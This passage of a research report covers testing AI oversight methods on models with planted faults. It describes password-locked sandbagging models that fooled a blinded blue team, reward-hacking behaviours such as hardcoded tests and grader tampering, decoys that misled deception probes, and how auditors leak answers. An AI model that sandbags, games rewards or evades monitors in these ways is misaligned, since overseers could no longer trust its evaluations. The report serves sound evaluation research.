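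Two further results help to separate them. Models trained on demonstrations were part of the development set, yet the tools that use a model's internals hardly helped there either, so unfamiliarity can't explain that failure. The best tool generates varied text openings for the model to continue. On document-trained models, its success rate fell only from 86.6 per cent of audits with milder training to 82.6 per cent with the tougher kind, which the developers had not tuned on. This tool benefits from the traces that documents leave in a model, which evidently survived the tougher training.

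On models that had both learned from demonstrations and gone through the tougher training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat access, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who had tested only on document-trained models with milder training would have expected much better results.

### A small judge trained on four behaviours

An informal experiment on AuditBench tests this more directly. One researcher fine-tuned a judge with about two billion parameters to score transcripts for signs of misalignment. The 413 training examples came from models with four of the benchmark's behaviours: secret loyalty, invented citations, self-promotion, and writing reward functions that a model could exploit. An investigator based on Claude Sonnet could call the judge during an audit.

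In an early trial, the investigator's success rate rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it had to use the judge. The researcher then ran 25 audits of each of five behaviours that were not already easy and on which the judge had seemed to have some effect, and the overall gain disappeared. The early gain may have been a small example of the selection luck described earlier.

The judge's effect stood out on two behaviours, both from its training. The investigator's success rate rose on exploitable reward functions, which it had previously found hard to detect, and fell on secret loyalty, which it had often found without help. The researcher also tested two behaviours that were not in the judge's training. The success rate fell by 16 percentage points on hardcoded test cases and barely changed on the other behaviour.

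The most interesting comparison is between hardcoded test cases and invented citations, which were equally difficult by one measure: without the judge, the investigator found each in about 32 per cent of audits. With the judge, success rose by 16 points on invented citations, which the judge had trained on, and fell by 16 points on hardcoding, which it had not. One would expect this if the judge had learned to recognise particular behaviours. But with 25 audits per behaviour, a 16-point change is only four audits. If there were also 25 audits per behaviour without the judge, the 32-point difference between the two changes has a standard error of about 18 points, which is too large for a firm conclusion. The two behaviours may also differ in ways that the success rate doesn't capture.

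### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would train several groups of model variants, each against an evaluator with a different kind of weakness, and withhold entire groups from the detector's developers. RH-Detect and AuditBench each use part of this design. RH-Detect withholds datasets, and AuditBench withholds behaviours that were not planted through a degraded evaluator.

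The central comparison should use the same test cases for two detectors. Suppose the held-out family is leaked answers. Both detectors start from the same model and use the same training method and the same number of examples. One learns from hardcoding, keyword padding and leaked answers. The other learns from hardcoding, keyword padding and grader tampering. The researchers then test both on new variants that exploit leaked answers, together with matched controls. The cost of unfamiliarity for family f is

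cost(f) = AUROC with f in development − AUROC without f in development.

Both detectors face the same cases, so the difficulty of the family affects both scores and largely cancels out in the difference. If the detector trained on the family scores 0.95 and the one that was not scores 0.93, what the second detector learned carries over to the new family. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.65, detection depends heavily on having trained on the family. If they are 0.62 and 0.60, leaked answers are hard for this kind of detector whether or not it has trained on them, and the low held-out score is not evidence of overfitting. With only the held-out score of 0.60, a reader could not tell this last case from a real failure to generalise.

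The researchers would then repeat the comparison, holding out each family in turn. They should keep the tasks, output format and planting route the same throughout, because the results above show that changing any of these can move a score as much as a new family might. They also need to check that the variants in the development set have not picked up the held-out habit on their own, as happened when models trained to tamper with a grader began to hardcode.

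A team that adjusts a detector by hand can't develop it a second time without remembering the first attempt. The comparison would therefore need separate teams, randomly assigned to different development families, and enough of them to average out differences in skill. That makes it much more expensive than retraining a model.

For trained detectors, part of the work would take little compute. Each training run in RH-Detect's left-out-dataset experiment took fewer than 500 steps on one graphics processor. Researchers could relabel its hacks by the evaluator weakness they exploit, remove one weakness at a time from all the datasets, and replace the removed examples with others. The hacks would still come mostly from prompted models, but if detectors did much worse on a weakness when it was left out, that would be a good reason to run the full experiment.

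## How can the people who build oversight methods be kept blind?

Researchers can hide a family of weaknesses from a trained detector by leaving it out of the training data. Hiding it from developers is harder, because they talk to colleagues, read papers and notice small details of a test. Test organisers therefore have to decide which facts to hide and from whom.

### What there is to hide

Five facts about a set of models could help somebody aim at the answer.

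| Hidden fact | What somebody could do with it |
|---|---|
| The weakness family | Search only for its usual signs, such as test values copied into code |
| The instance | Search for the rewarded feature itself, such as one keyword |
| The planting route | Look for traces of that kind of training, such as leaked documents |
| The share of faulty models | Stop after finding that many and clear the rest unexamined |
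| Whether any model is faulty | Report the oddest thing found, since something must be there |

Developers should not know the held-out families while they can still change their method. The auditors who apply the finished method should not know any of these facts about the models they examine. In practice, developers and auditors are often the same people.

AuditBench hides some of these facts and reveals others. Sheshadri and colleagues told the investigator in its instructions, and again during the audit, that its target had a planted behaviour. They also listed things that would not count, such as refusals and garbled text. Every target had a planted behaviour and the investigator could make ten predictions, so there was no penalty for a wrong one.

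Some tools used a helper model to write test scenarios, and the helper's instructions gave an extra hint by ruling out harmful or toxic behaviour and pointing to more general worries about AI safety. The three most successful tools in the benchmark all had this helper. The hint may explain a little of their lead, but the variety of prompts they generated probably mattered more.

### Who may talk to whom

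A blinded test needs people in three roles. Planters train the faulty models, developers build and apply the oversight method, and scorers hold the answer key and grade the developers' report. Planters and scorers can talk freely. Developers should not discuss the test with planters, and should send questions to the scorers in writing so the scorers can check their own replies for hints.

Planters who know which signs the method depends on can choose weaknesses that lack those signs. This works well for finding out how the method fails, but it gives a poor estimate of how well the method handles weaknesses that nobody chose with it in mind. For that estimate, planters should choose the families of weaknesses before they learn how the method works.

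Scorers can be biased too, because a case against a model looks weaker to someone who knows the model is sound. They should grade the quality of the evidence before they see the answer key. AuditBench's scoring model received only the true behaviour and the investigator's predictions, so it could not directly favour one tool.

### The sandbagging game

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a blinded test with all three roles. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team of three or four people prepared models, some of which concealed their abilities during tests. A blue team of similar size tried to identify those models, and a referee enforced the rules and judged the result.

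The red team planted its faults by password-locking, not with a degraded evaluator. Password-locking trains a model to perform badly unless its input contains a particular string. The faulty models learned to imitate a weaker model, and no judge rewarded their answers. The game is therefore useful mainly as evidence about blinded testing, and much less as evidence about detecting reward hacking.

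The blue team received five models and their results on up to five sets of tasks. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be sound, but not with the other four. To win, it had to assign a suspicion of at least 90 per cent to each faulty model and at most 50 per cent to each sound one. It also had to support its accusations with understandable evidence.

| Model | What the red team did | Truth | Suspicion after phase 1 | Suspicion after phase 2 |
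|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained it to imitate a weaker model on many tasks | Faulty | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Trained it to do badly on computer-security exercises only | Faulty | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Trained it to overuse double negatives and repeat multiple-choice options | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Trained it to switch languages while reasoning | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Padded a small model with layers that do nothing | Sound | 95% | 95% |

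In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different instructions to bring out hidden ability, and used deception probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity. It classified only Oak correctly, and partly for the wrong reason. It put its suspicion that Oak was holding back at 92 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks where Oak was not, and at 75 per cent on the security exercises where it was. In its report, the team recommended Cedar, a faulty model, as the only one fit to deploy.

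The second phase gave the team 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. The team fine-tuned models on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much they improved. Cedar improved strongly on several tasks, so the team now identified it correctly. The team also cleared Maple, but it ran out of time to train on the security exercises. Training Oak on other tasks did not change its results on those exercises, and the team's suspicion of Oak fell to 49 per cent.

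The blue team was therefore right about two of the five models. If it had called all five sound without looking at them, it would have been right about three. The suspicion figures may also be inflated, since Taylor and colleagues think the blue team exaggerated its confidence to reach the 90 per cent needed to win.

### What each side learned from the trial game

Before the final game, the teams played a trial with five simpler models. The blue team had 40 person-hours and did well, assigning 91 per cent suspicion to one faulty model, Tarun, and 49 per cent to the other, Beren, but no more than 30 per cent to any sound model.

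The red team learned to plant less obvious faults. It had trained Tarun on answers from a model told to make plausible mistakes, but Tarun's mistakes looked deliberate, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. Beren had learned from the genuine mistakes of weaker models and was harder to catch. For the final game, the red team therefore trained both faulty models to imitate a weaker model. Cedar learned to match the weaker model's probabilities for every possible next token, which made the imitation even closer.

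The blue team had the most success in the trial by reading transcripts, the method that Cedar later defeated. The team also found that some apparent gains from changing a model's instructions disappeared when it repeated the test. The trial models became more useful once the team knew which were faulty, because it could use them to check that training on one example raised the performance of faulty models.

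A trial also lets organisers check for leaks. Taylor and colleagues used theirs to test the handover of models and the barriers between the teams, but one possible leak remained. All four faulty models in the two games started from Llama 3.3 70B, and none of the sound models in the final game did. Anyone who noticed this pattern could have picked out Cedar and Oak as faulty without finding a fault in either. The rules did forbid the blue team from working out which models the red team had started from, because it could then have compared each model with its original. In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom write that the two halves of the red team could have avoided sharing a starting model if they had communicated more.

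### Why the sound models mattered

If the final game had contained only Cedar and Oak, both faulty, the blue team would have seemed to do respectably in the first phase by catching one of the two. Nobody would have known that it also suspected every sound model. Taylor and Bloom note that earlier studies had used either a blinded team or sound models, but not both. For instance, the earlier audit of a model that exploited reward-model biases had blinded teams but no sound models.

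The sound models also had to look suspicious. In the trial they were unmodified, so a team could have done well just by detecting fine-tuned models. For the final game, the red team turned Baobab and Maple into benign decoys by giving them harmless oddities. It gave Oak the same oddities as Baobab, so that having them would not prove a model sound.

The decoys worked very well. Double negatives set off the deception probes, even though the red team had not trained any model against the probes. An AI agent that read transcripts for the blue team took Baobab's 49.9 per cent accuracy on one test as a sign that the model was deliberately aiming for an unremarkable score. Yew was a padded copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which the blue team also used as its trusted reference. The team expected the models under test to be more capable than the reference and became suspicious when Yew was not.

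Decoys must actually be sound, which can be hard to establish. Taylor and colleagues required each decoy to score within five percentage points of its original model on every task in the game. They left out some combinations of model and task because training had damaged performance too much.

A test with degraded evaluators needs decoys as well as control variants, to show whether the method mistakes a harmless habit for a fault. For hardcoding, a decoy might quote the test values from the prompt in its comments and then write a correct, general program. A monitor that only searches for copied values would flag it.

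### Blinded and after-the-fact results

After the game, the two teams worked together on methods that the blue team had not tried or had not finished. By then everybody knew which models were faulty, and that knowledge can help even when nobody means to use it. For example, Maple's deception-probe scores had looked high during the game compared with scores on a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when Maple's scores were compared with those on a larger and more varied set. The larger set is arguably the better choice, but a blinded team with both results would have had to choose between them without knowing that Maple was sound.

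The researchers also examined Cedar with a sparse autoencoder. A feature associated with incorrect information was more active during tests than in ordinary chat, but it was not among the most active features. Its importance as a clue was clearest in comparisons with the unlocked and original models, which the blue team did not have. In the original Llama 3.3 70B, which was not sandbagging, the most active feature during tests was associated with refusing unethical requests, and a blinded team could easily have mistaken that for evidence of a fault.

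Some after-the-fact results deserve more weight than these. The blue team had already chosen to train on a single example, and only a lack of time stopped it from doing so on the security exercises. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. They had little room to adjust the method to fit the known answer, so the blue team would probably have caught Oak with more time. It would still have struggled to clear every sound model, since the same training raised Baobab's score on a set of science questions by 10 points.

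If a method looks promising after unblinding, its developers should stop changing it and test it again on new models whose status they do not know.

### A blinding protocol for degraded evaluators

The following procedure adapts the game to model variants trained against degraded evaluators.

1. **Write the briefing.** The organisers decide what the auditors may know, based on the real audit that the test is meant to represent.
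2. **Train the models.** From one starting model, the planters train faulty variants against degraded evaluators, and controls and decoys against undamaged ones. They keep the tasks, output format and number of training steps the same. They then confirm that the faulty variants have learned their faults and that the others have not.
3. **Draw lots.** For each place in the test, a scorer tosses a coin to decide whether a faulty or a sound model fills it. Finding a fault in one model then gives no information about the next, and the planters cannot reveal the final selection because they do not know it.
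4. **Clean the files.** The scorer gives the models random names and removes training settings, logs and dates. Somebody who took no part in the planting then tries to identify the faulty models from the files alone. If that person does clearly better than chance, the scorer cleans the files again.
5. **Commit to the answers.** The scorer writes down the answer key and the rules for a correct finding, and publishes a digital fingerprint of the document.
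6. **Freeze the method.** Before receiving the models, the developers deposit their code, prompts and alarm thresholds. If people will conduct the audit, they deposit a plan and a time limit.
7. **Run the test.** For each model, the developers state how likely it is to be faulty and describe the suspected fault. They report any information that reached them by accident, as the blue team had to do.
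8. **Unblind once.** The scorer grades the evidence, then publishes the answer key so that anybody can check it against the fingerprint. The developers label all later analysis as after-the-fact.

The fingerprint in step 5 is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so a scorer who publishes one cannot quietly change the key later. But a short answer key needs some protection against guessing. If each of twelve models is either sound or has one of seven kinds of weakness, there are 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible keys. A modern graphics card could hash all of them within minutes and find the match. The scorer should therefore compute

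h = H(key + r),

where H is the hash function, + means joining the two texts, and r is a long random string that stays secret until unblinding.

A committed key can still be wrong, for example if a control learned to hack during ordinary training. The scorer should then publish the original score, the corrected score, and the reason for the change.

The organisers should also fix the number of phases in advance. In the sandbagging game, the blue team did not learn its results between the two phases. But after seeing the first results, the organisers decided to allow training, and a team that suddenly receives more powerful tools may suspect that it has done badly.

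Blinding also slows a test down. Taylor and colleagues found it hard to divide the work and coordinate the teams' deadlines.

### Blinding an AI auditor

Unlike a human team, an AI auditor can start each audit with no memory of the last one, which let Sheshadri and colleagues run their investigator sixteen times on every model with every tool. But the auditor's developers do remember. Once they have read its logs from a held-out variant, any change they make to the auditor is no longer blind.

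Organisers can also measure how much an auditor remembers about published variants by asking it to predict the planted fault before it has access to the target. If it names the fault in 30 per cent of these attempts and 45 per cent of full audits, at most 15 percentage points of its success depend on examining the model. New variants with unfamiliar names reduce how much the auditor can remember, and organisers should keep them unpublished until the test is over.

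Hints in the prompt are harder to recognise. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test whether an auditor could provoke reward hacking in coding tasks. A panel of three judge models scored each audit from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour appeared. When GPT-5.6 Sol audited Grok 4.5, the average score over twenty audits was 1.7. It rose to 6.1 when the auditor could also read transcripts of Grok 4.5 on ImpossibleBench, the set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The average also rose for the other three pairs of auditor and target.

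The prompt had given the auditors both the transcripts and the abstract of the ImpossibleBench paper. In a follow-up experiment, the abstract alone produced most of the increase, which had seemed to come from useful information about the targets in the transcripts. When Slater and colleagues switched to a scenario that described reward hacking differently, their judges found no benefit from the transcripts.

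The auditors in this experiment knew from the start which behaviour to provoke, and nobody had planted a fault in the targets. The results therefore don't measure how much a hint would help an auditor identify a hidden fault. They are still a good reason to treat every sentence of background as a possible hint, because even material that describes no fault can change the outcome. When Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself, adding an ordinary codebase for inspiration lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3. Organisers should use the same prompt for every model in the test and deposit it with the frozen method.

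Names can also reveal answers. Some model names in the sandbagging game accidentally matched code names from earlier tests at the Institute, so a blue team member might have connected a name with an older model. An AI agent can also read folder names, configuration files and anything it finds on the web. AuditBench's instructions restricted the investigator to its own working folder. In a blinded test, the organisers should also enforce such limits with access controls, and block searches for published models and training data.

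### Does blinding waste expertise?

An auditor inside an AI company may know how the model was trained, which evaluators scored it and what went wrong. Somebody who can read the scoring code might find in five minutes a rule that rewards a keyword, without questioning the model. A method that would work well for people who have this code may fail a test that hides it. Such a test may also favour methods that don't use inside knowledge.

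This objection to hiding everything is fair. Test designers can meet it by deciding in advance what a real auditor would know and hiding only the rest. Real auditors may know facts about a model's training, such as its starting point, its tasks and the type of evaluator. They cannot know facts that exist only because somebody designed a test, such as the number of faulty models or the list of weaknesses considered for planting. When a weakness arises naturally, they do not even know that there is something to find.

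The sandbagging game followed this principle for one kind of auditor, an outside evaluator with limited time. The blue team received the models' weights and test results but no information about how the models were trained. It could not compare the five models, because an outside evaluator would usually have only one and because models from the same red team might share artificial similarities. A test for a company's own auditors would need a briefing that included training logs and the evaluator's code.

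Some planted weaknesses are trivial to find if developers are given the scoring program's code. A condition that gives full reward for the word "else" is obvious in a twenty-line file. Whoever plants the weakness should put it where a real mistake might occur, in a scoring program of realistic length. This is less of a problem with a reward model, because its preferences are stored in millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read directly.

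Organisers who are unsure what a real auditor would know can run the test under two briefings, such as with and without the training logs, using a different team or a fresh copy of an AI auditor for each. If the auditors given the logs find many more faults, the logs are worth supplying in real audits.

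## How should held-out families be scored, and how many are needed?

Blinding keeps developers from seeing the held-out families until the final test. Organisers must then decide what the results show about the method, and the small number of families limits what they can claim.

### Running the test

Developers need to choose an alarm threshold before they freeze the method. They might pick the threshold at which a monitor flags 5 per cent of transcripts from the development controls. The same threshold then applies to every held-out family, because nobody could adjust it for a particular family without using the answer key. Quan and colleagues followed this rule when they left out one dataset at a time and chose both the threshold and the detector version to test without using that dataset.

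The organisers also write down in advance what counts as missing a family. They might count a monitor as missing a family if it flags fewer than half of the faulty transcripts, and an audit as missing one if the auditor identifies the fault in fewer than half of the variants.

The monitor then scores the held-out variants and their controls in a single run. The organisers report the detection rate for each family, the lowest of those rates, the false-alarm rate on the controls, and the gap between the development and held-out detection rates. The table shows invented results for a monitor that flagged 95 per cent of the faulty transcripts in an average development family.

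| Held-out family | Faulty transcripts | Flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | 300 | 288 | 96% |
| A grader the model can alter | 300 | 282 | 94% |
| Incomplete checks | 250 | 230 | 92% |
| Surface preferences | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| Missing information | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All transcripts together | 1,000 | 885 | 88.5% |

Suppose the monitor also flagged 40 of 500 held-out control transcripts, a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on the development controls at the same threshold.

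### What a pooled average can hide

The monitor missed one family completely, but that family supplied only a twentieth of the transcripts, so the pooled detection rate of 88.5 per cent is only 6.5 percentage points below the development rate. If each family counts equally, the average is 73 per cent and the gap is 22 points. Each family's rate is still needed, because an average of 80 per cent across five families could mean that the monitor caught 80 per cent of every family, or that it caught everything in four families and nothing in the fifth.

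RH-Detect contains a real example of this. Qwen 3.5 Flash classified 93.1 per cent of all cases correctly, but only 31 of the 43 environment-exploitation cases (72.1 per cent). If it had got all 43 wrong, its overall accuracy would have fallen by just 0.6 percentage points, to 92.5 per cent.

Pooling can distort the AUROC too. A pooled AUROC compares hacks from one dataset with clean answers from another, so it depends partly on whether the detector scores some datasets higher overall. Quan and colleagues found that GPT-5 Nano had a pooled AUROC of 0.817 but averaged 0.857 when they calculated it within each dataset. For Qwen 3.5 Flash, the pooled AUROC was higher than the within-dataset average (0.962 against 0.943). Organisers should therefore compare each family's faulty transcripts with that family's own controls.

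The worst family's measured rate is usually too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy figures. Suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of cases in each of ten families. With 20 independent transcripts per family, the lowest observed rate will average about 79 per cent, compared with about 87 per cent with 200 transcripts. A confidence interval for each family shows whether a low rate could be due to chance.

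As described earlier, harder families and lucky selection in development can also widen the gap.

### Why more transcripts soon stop helping

A monitor tends to succeed or fail on transcripts from the same family together. If it doesn't recognise padding, it will miss the hundredth padded essay for the same reason it missed the first. Treating the hundred essays as independent evidence is a mistake that statisticians call pseudoreplication.

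Survey researchers have a correction for this, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to automated classifiers. It starts from the intra-class correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. For groups of equal size B, the design effect is

DEFF = 1 + ρ(B − 1).

Dividing the number of transcripts by the design effect gives the number of independent transcripts that would carry the same information.

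If 1,000 transcripts are split into five families of 200, with a within-family correlation of 0.3, they give about as much information as 16 independent transcripts, because the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7. At an average detection rate of 80 per cent, this correlation means that the family rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, which is plausible for families that differ a lot. Ignoring the grouping would give a 95 per cent margin of error of ±2.5 percentage points. The corrected margin is √60.7, or about 7.8, times as wide, at about ±19 points.

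Collecting ten times as many transcripts from the same five families would barely increase the effective number of transcripts. The design effect would rise to 600.7, so the 10,000 transcripts would still be equivalent to fewer than 17 independent ones. As B grows, the effective number approaches the number of families divided by ρ, here 5/0.3 = 16.7. If the organisers spread the original 1,000 transcripts over ten families, the effective number would double to about 33. If all results within a family were identical, each family would count as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes for groups of related test questions.

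Standard errors that allow for grouping are unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, tests that should raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time do so 8 to 12 per cent of the time. Five or ten families is fewer still, so even the ±19 points above is probably too narrow.

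Extra transcripts help show whether the monitor catches a particular family. They help most when they come from several variants with different instances of the weakness, because transcripts from one variant resemble each other.

### What a clean result proves

The best possible result is that the method misses none of the held-out families. Suppose it would miss a share q of all the families it might face. If the organisers draw n families at random, the chance that the method catches them all is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

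q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A method that misses 26 per cent of all families would still miss none in a test of ten families one time in twenty. The table gives this limit on the miss rate for several numbers of families, both when the method misses none and when it misses one.

| Held-out families | Upper limit with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
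| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |

The method would have to catch 59 families without a miss to lower the limit to 5 per cent, and 299 to lower it to 1 per cent.

Doctors use a simpler version of this bound for complications they have not yet observed. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend 3/n as the upper limit when a surgeon has operated on n patients without a complication. They state the rule for n above 30. For five families, the rule gives 60 per cent, well above the exact 45 per cent, so tests with few families need the full formula.

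Requiring no misses also rules out many good methods. A method that misses only 5 per cent of families would pass a ten-family test about 60 per cent of the time, but a thirty-family test only 21 per cent. Organisers with many families may prefer to allow one miss and accept the weaker limit.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far n clean results should shift the odds between two hypotheses. She uses the likelihood ratio [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ, where q₁ and q₀ are the failure rates under the worse and the better hypothesis. Suppose a monitor misses 20 per cent of families under the worse hypothesis and 10 per cent under the better one. Ten clean families give (0.8/0.9)¹⁰ = 0.31, so the odds on the worse hypothesis fall to about a third of what they were. If the rates are 2 and 1 per cent, the ratio is 0.90 and the same result barely changes the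 odds.

By the same measure, the choice of families matters as well as their number. Suppose a monitor that only matches copied values would catch a certain kind of family 30 per cent of the time, and a monitor with broader ability would catch it 90 per cent of the time. If the monitor being tested catches all three of three such families, the odds that it only matches copied values fall to (0.3/0.9)³, or one twenty-seventh, of what they were. A family that both kinds of monitor would catch equally often leaves the odds unchanged. However, this calculation needs believable values for the two rates, and the upper limits in the table apply only if the families are drawn at random rather than picked by hand.

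### Are the families a random sample?

Held-out families are rarely a random sample, because researchers favour weaknesses that are quick to plant and easy to label. If a method misses none of ten such families, the upper confidence limit of 26 per cent on its miss rate applies only to families selected in the same way. If weaknesses that are harder to plant are also harder to detect, the miss rate across all families could be much higher.

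The families may not be independent either. Models trained to exploit one weakness sometimes exploit others, and two families can leave the same trace in a transcript. If ten families form five pairs, and a method always catches or misses both members of a pair, n is five and the limit is 45 per cent.

There are also too few families, since only seven recur in the literature. Even if the organisers held out all seven, leaving none for development, a result with no failures would still give an upper limit of 35 per cent. They could reach thirty families by dividing them more finely, for example by separating a preference for long answers from a preference for bullet points, but the smaller families would be less independent of one another.

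Organisers can make the assumption true for a list they write themselves. Suppose they list twenty families that the developers have not worked on, draw ten at random, and find that the method misses none. If it would miss four of the twenty, the chance of drawing none of those four would be 4.3 per cent. If it would miss three, the chance would be 10.5 per cent. Because the draw was random, the organisers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the method would miss at most three of the ten families they didn't test.

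### How repeated scoring leaks the answers

All these limits assume that developers finished the method before learning anything about its held-out score. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that once information from a test set has reached the developer, that set can never again be a true test set in the strictest sense.

Each score adds to the leak because developers can use it to choose their next question. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) compares how the error grows when developers request k scores from the same n cases. If they choose all k questions beforehand, the largest error grows roughly as √((log k)/n). It can grow as √(k/n) if they choose each question after seeing earlier scores. For 100 questions, the second expression is more than four times the first.

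*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a competitor could exploit this in a machine-learning competition without learning anything about the task. The competitor submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. In the paper's simulation, the leaderboard scored submissions on 4,000 of 12,000 hidden labels. The final submission scored well on those 4,000 but no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

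Honest developers can produce a weaker form of the same effect if they keep only the edits that raise the held-out score.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Two well-known methods let developers use a test set many times by limiting what they learn about it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes the first, a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. Developers can examine the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through a program.

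Suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of cases in the training data. The program compares this with the monitor's detection rate on the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 5 percentage points, it returns the training figure, so the developers learn only that the rates roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out rate with random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold. After returning a fixed number of held-out rates, the program stops answering.

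With high probability, every answer the program gives before the budget runs out is close to the true rate for the whole population. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as only a limited number of those questions reveal overfitting. The proof assumes that the held-out cases are drawn independently from one population.

The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, is simpler. It compares each submission with the best earlier score. If the new score is higher by at least a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. Competitors therefore learn nothing from small changes in their scores, which stops them from accumulating lucky gains. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, whose error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test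 cases.

Repeated use does not always cause serious overfitting. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the ranking hardly changed, because the competitors had barely overfitted. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a test set only to check for clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder. But that competition scored its public leaderboard on 3,600 test cases.

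Neither method offers much protection with ten families. Suppose developers want ten scores, each within 20 percentage points of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence. Blum and Hardt's formula requires about 3,200 independent cases, even with the best choice of margin. The theorem for the reusable holdout requires more than 250,000 with a budget of one overfitted answer. The constants in both proofs are probably looser than necessary, but tighter ones could not make ten families enough. Even a single score from ten previously unused families has a margin of error of roughly ±31 percentage points if the method being tested catches about half of all families.

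Later work has not closed the gap. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the error from about 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. Ignoring constants, the error falls from 0.46 to 0.40 when n is ten. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) found that worst-case guarantees of this type need both a large dataset and many rounds to beat the simple alternative of using a fresh part of the data for each question.

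Thousands of transcripts don't satisfy these proofs either, since transcripts from the same family are not independent draws from the population of families.

### How many looks to allow

Dwork and colleagues show that if the earlier results given to developers fit into k bits, which allows 2ᵏ possible messages, they multiply the chance of a misleading later result by at most 2ᵏ. Organisers of small tests should therefore release the minimum, a single bit for pass or fail.

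Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, use this approach for medical software that its developers keep updating. After each test, the developers learn only whether the new version passed. Each history of passes and failures leads to a different next version, so the possible tests form a tree.

If testing stops at the first pass, only one branch matters: fail, fail again, and so on. Apart from the failures themselves, developers have learned nothing about the held-out families, so the versions that they would submit along this branch are fixed in advance. Suppose the organisers allow L looks and every version would miss a share q of all families. The chance that at least one version gets a clean result is at most L(1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

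q = 1 − (0.05/L)^(1/n).

| Families | 1 look | 2 looks | 5 looks | 10 looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 52% | 60% | 65% |
| 10 | 26% | 31% | 37% | 41% |
| 20 | 14% | 17% | 21% | 23% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 12% | 14% | 16% |

For two looks at ten families, reusing all ten is better than using five fresh families each time. At the same overall confidence, reusing all ten gives a limit of 31 per cent, while splitting them gives 52 per cent.

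To choose L, organisers first decide on the largest miss rate q* that they would accept after a clean result. The number of looks must then satisfy

L ≤ 0.05/(1 − q*)ⁿ.

For ten families and a limit of 30 per cent, this gives 1.8, so the organisers can allow one look. With the same ten families and a limit of 40 per cent, they can allow eight. With twenty families and a limit of 20 per cent, they can allow four. If the result is below one, they have too few families to support the claim.

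The limit rises sharply if developers receive a report on each family before they revise the method. A list of which of the n families it caught takes n bits, so the limit after one such report becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/n)/2. That is 63 per cent for ten families and 55 per cent for thirty, and it never falls below 50 per cent however many families there are. This is a worst case, and many revisions would not exploit the report fully. But a developer who learns that the monitor missed padded essays will probably add a check for padding, and a later pass on that family is then only weak evidence about how the monitor handles weaknesses the developer has not seen.

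The rule is also conservative because it treats successive versions as unrelated. Most revisions change little, so their results are strongly correlated. Feng and colleagues use this correlation to approve more good updates at the same error rate, but their procedures are more complicated and suit organisers who expect many versions.

Developers who share information must share a single allowance of looks. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts that one competitor holds. If five AI agents have two looks each and share a notebook, they effectively have ten looks. A team that quietly asks the scorer whether a failure was close has received more than one bit of information.

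With about ten held-out families, a single test on them is a sensible default. A second test is acceptable if the organisers planned for it and reveal only that the first attempt failed. They should publish the results for each family after the last test. Those families then become part of the development set, and any further test needs new ones.

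## Should weakness families be rotated between rounds?

Once developers use results on a held-out family to revise a method, that family becomes part of the development set. A programme that tests successive versions therefore needs new families for each round.

### What to release after a round

Using one secret set of weakness families in every round takes the least work and tests all methods on the same families. But repeated scores gradually leak information about the set, and nobody outside the organising team can check the answer key. Developers also can't study the cases they missed, so they learn little from a failure.

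Under full release, the organisers publish every variant, control and label after scoring. Developers can then learn from their failures, and other researchers can correct the key. The organisers have to build a new set for the next round, and the two rounds share no families.

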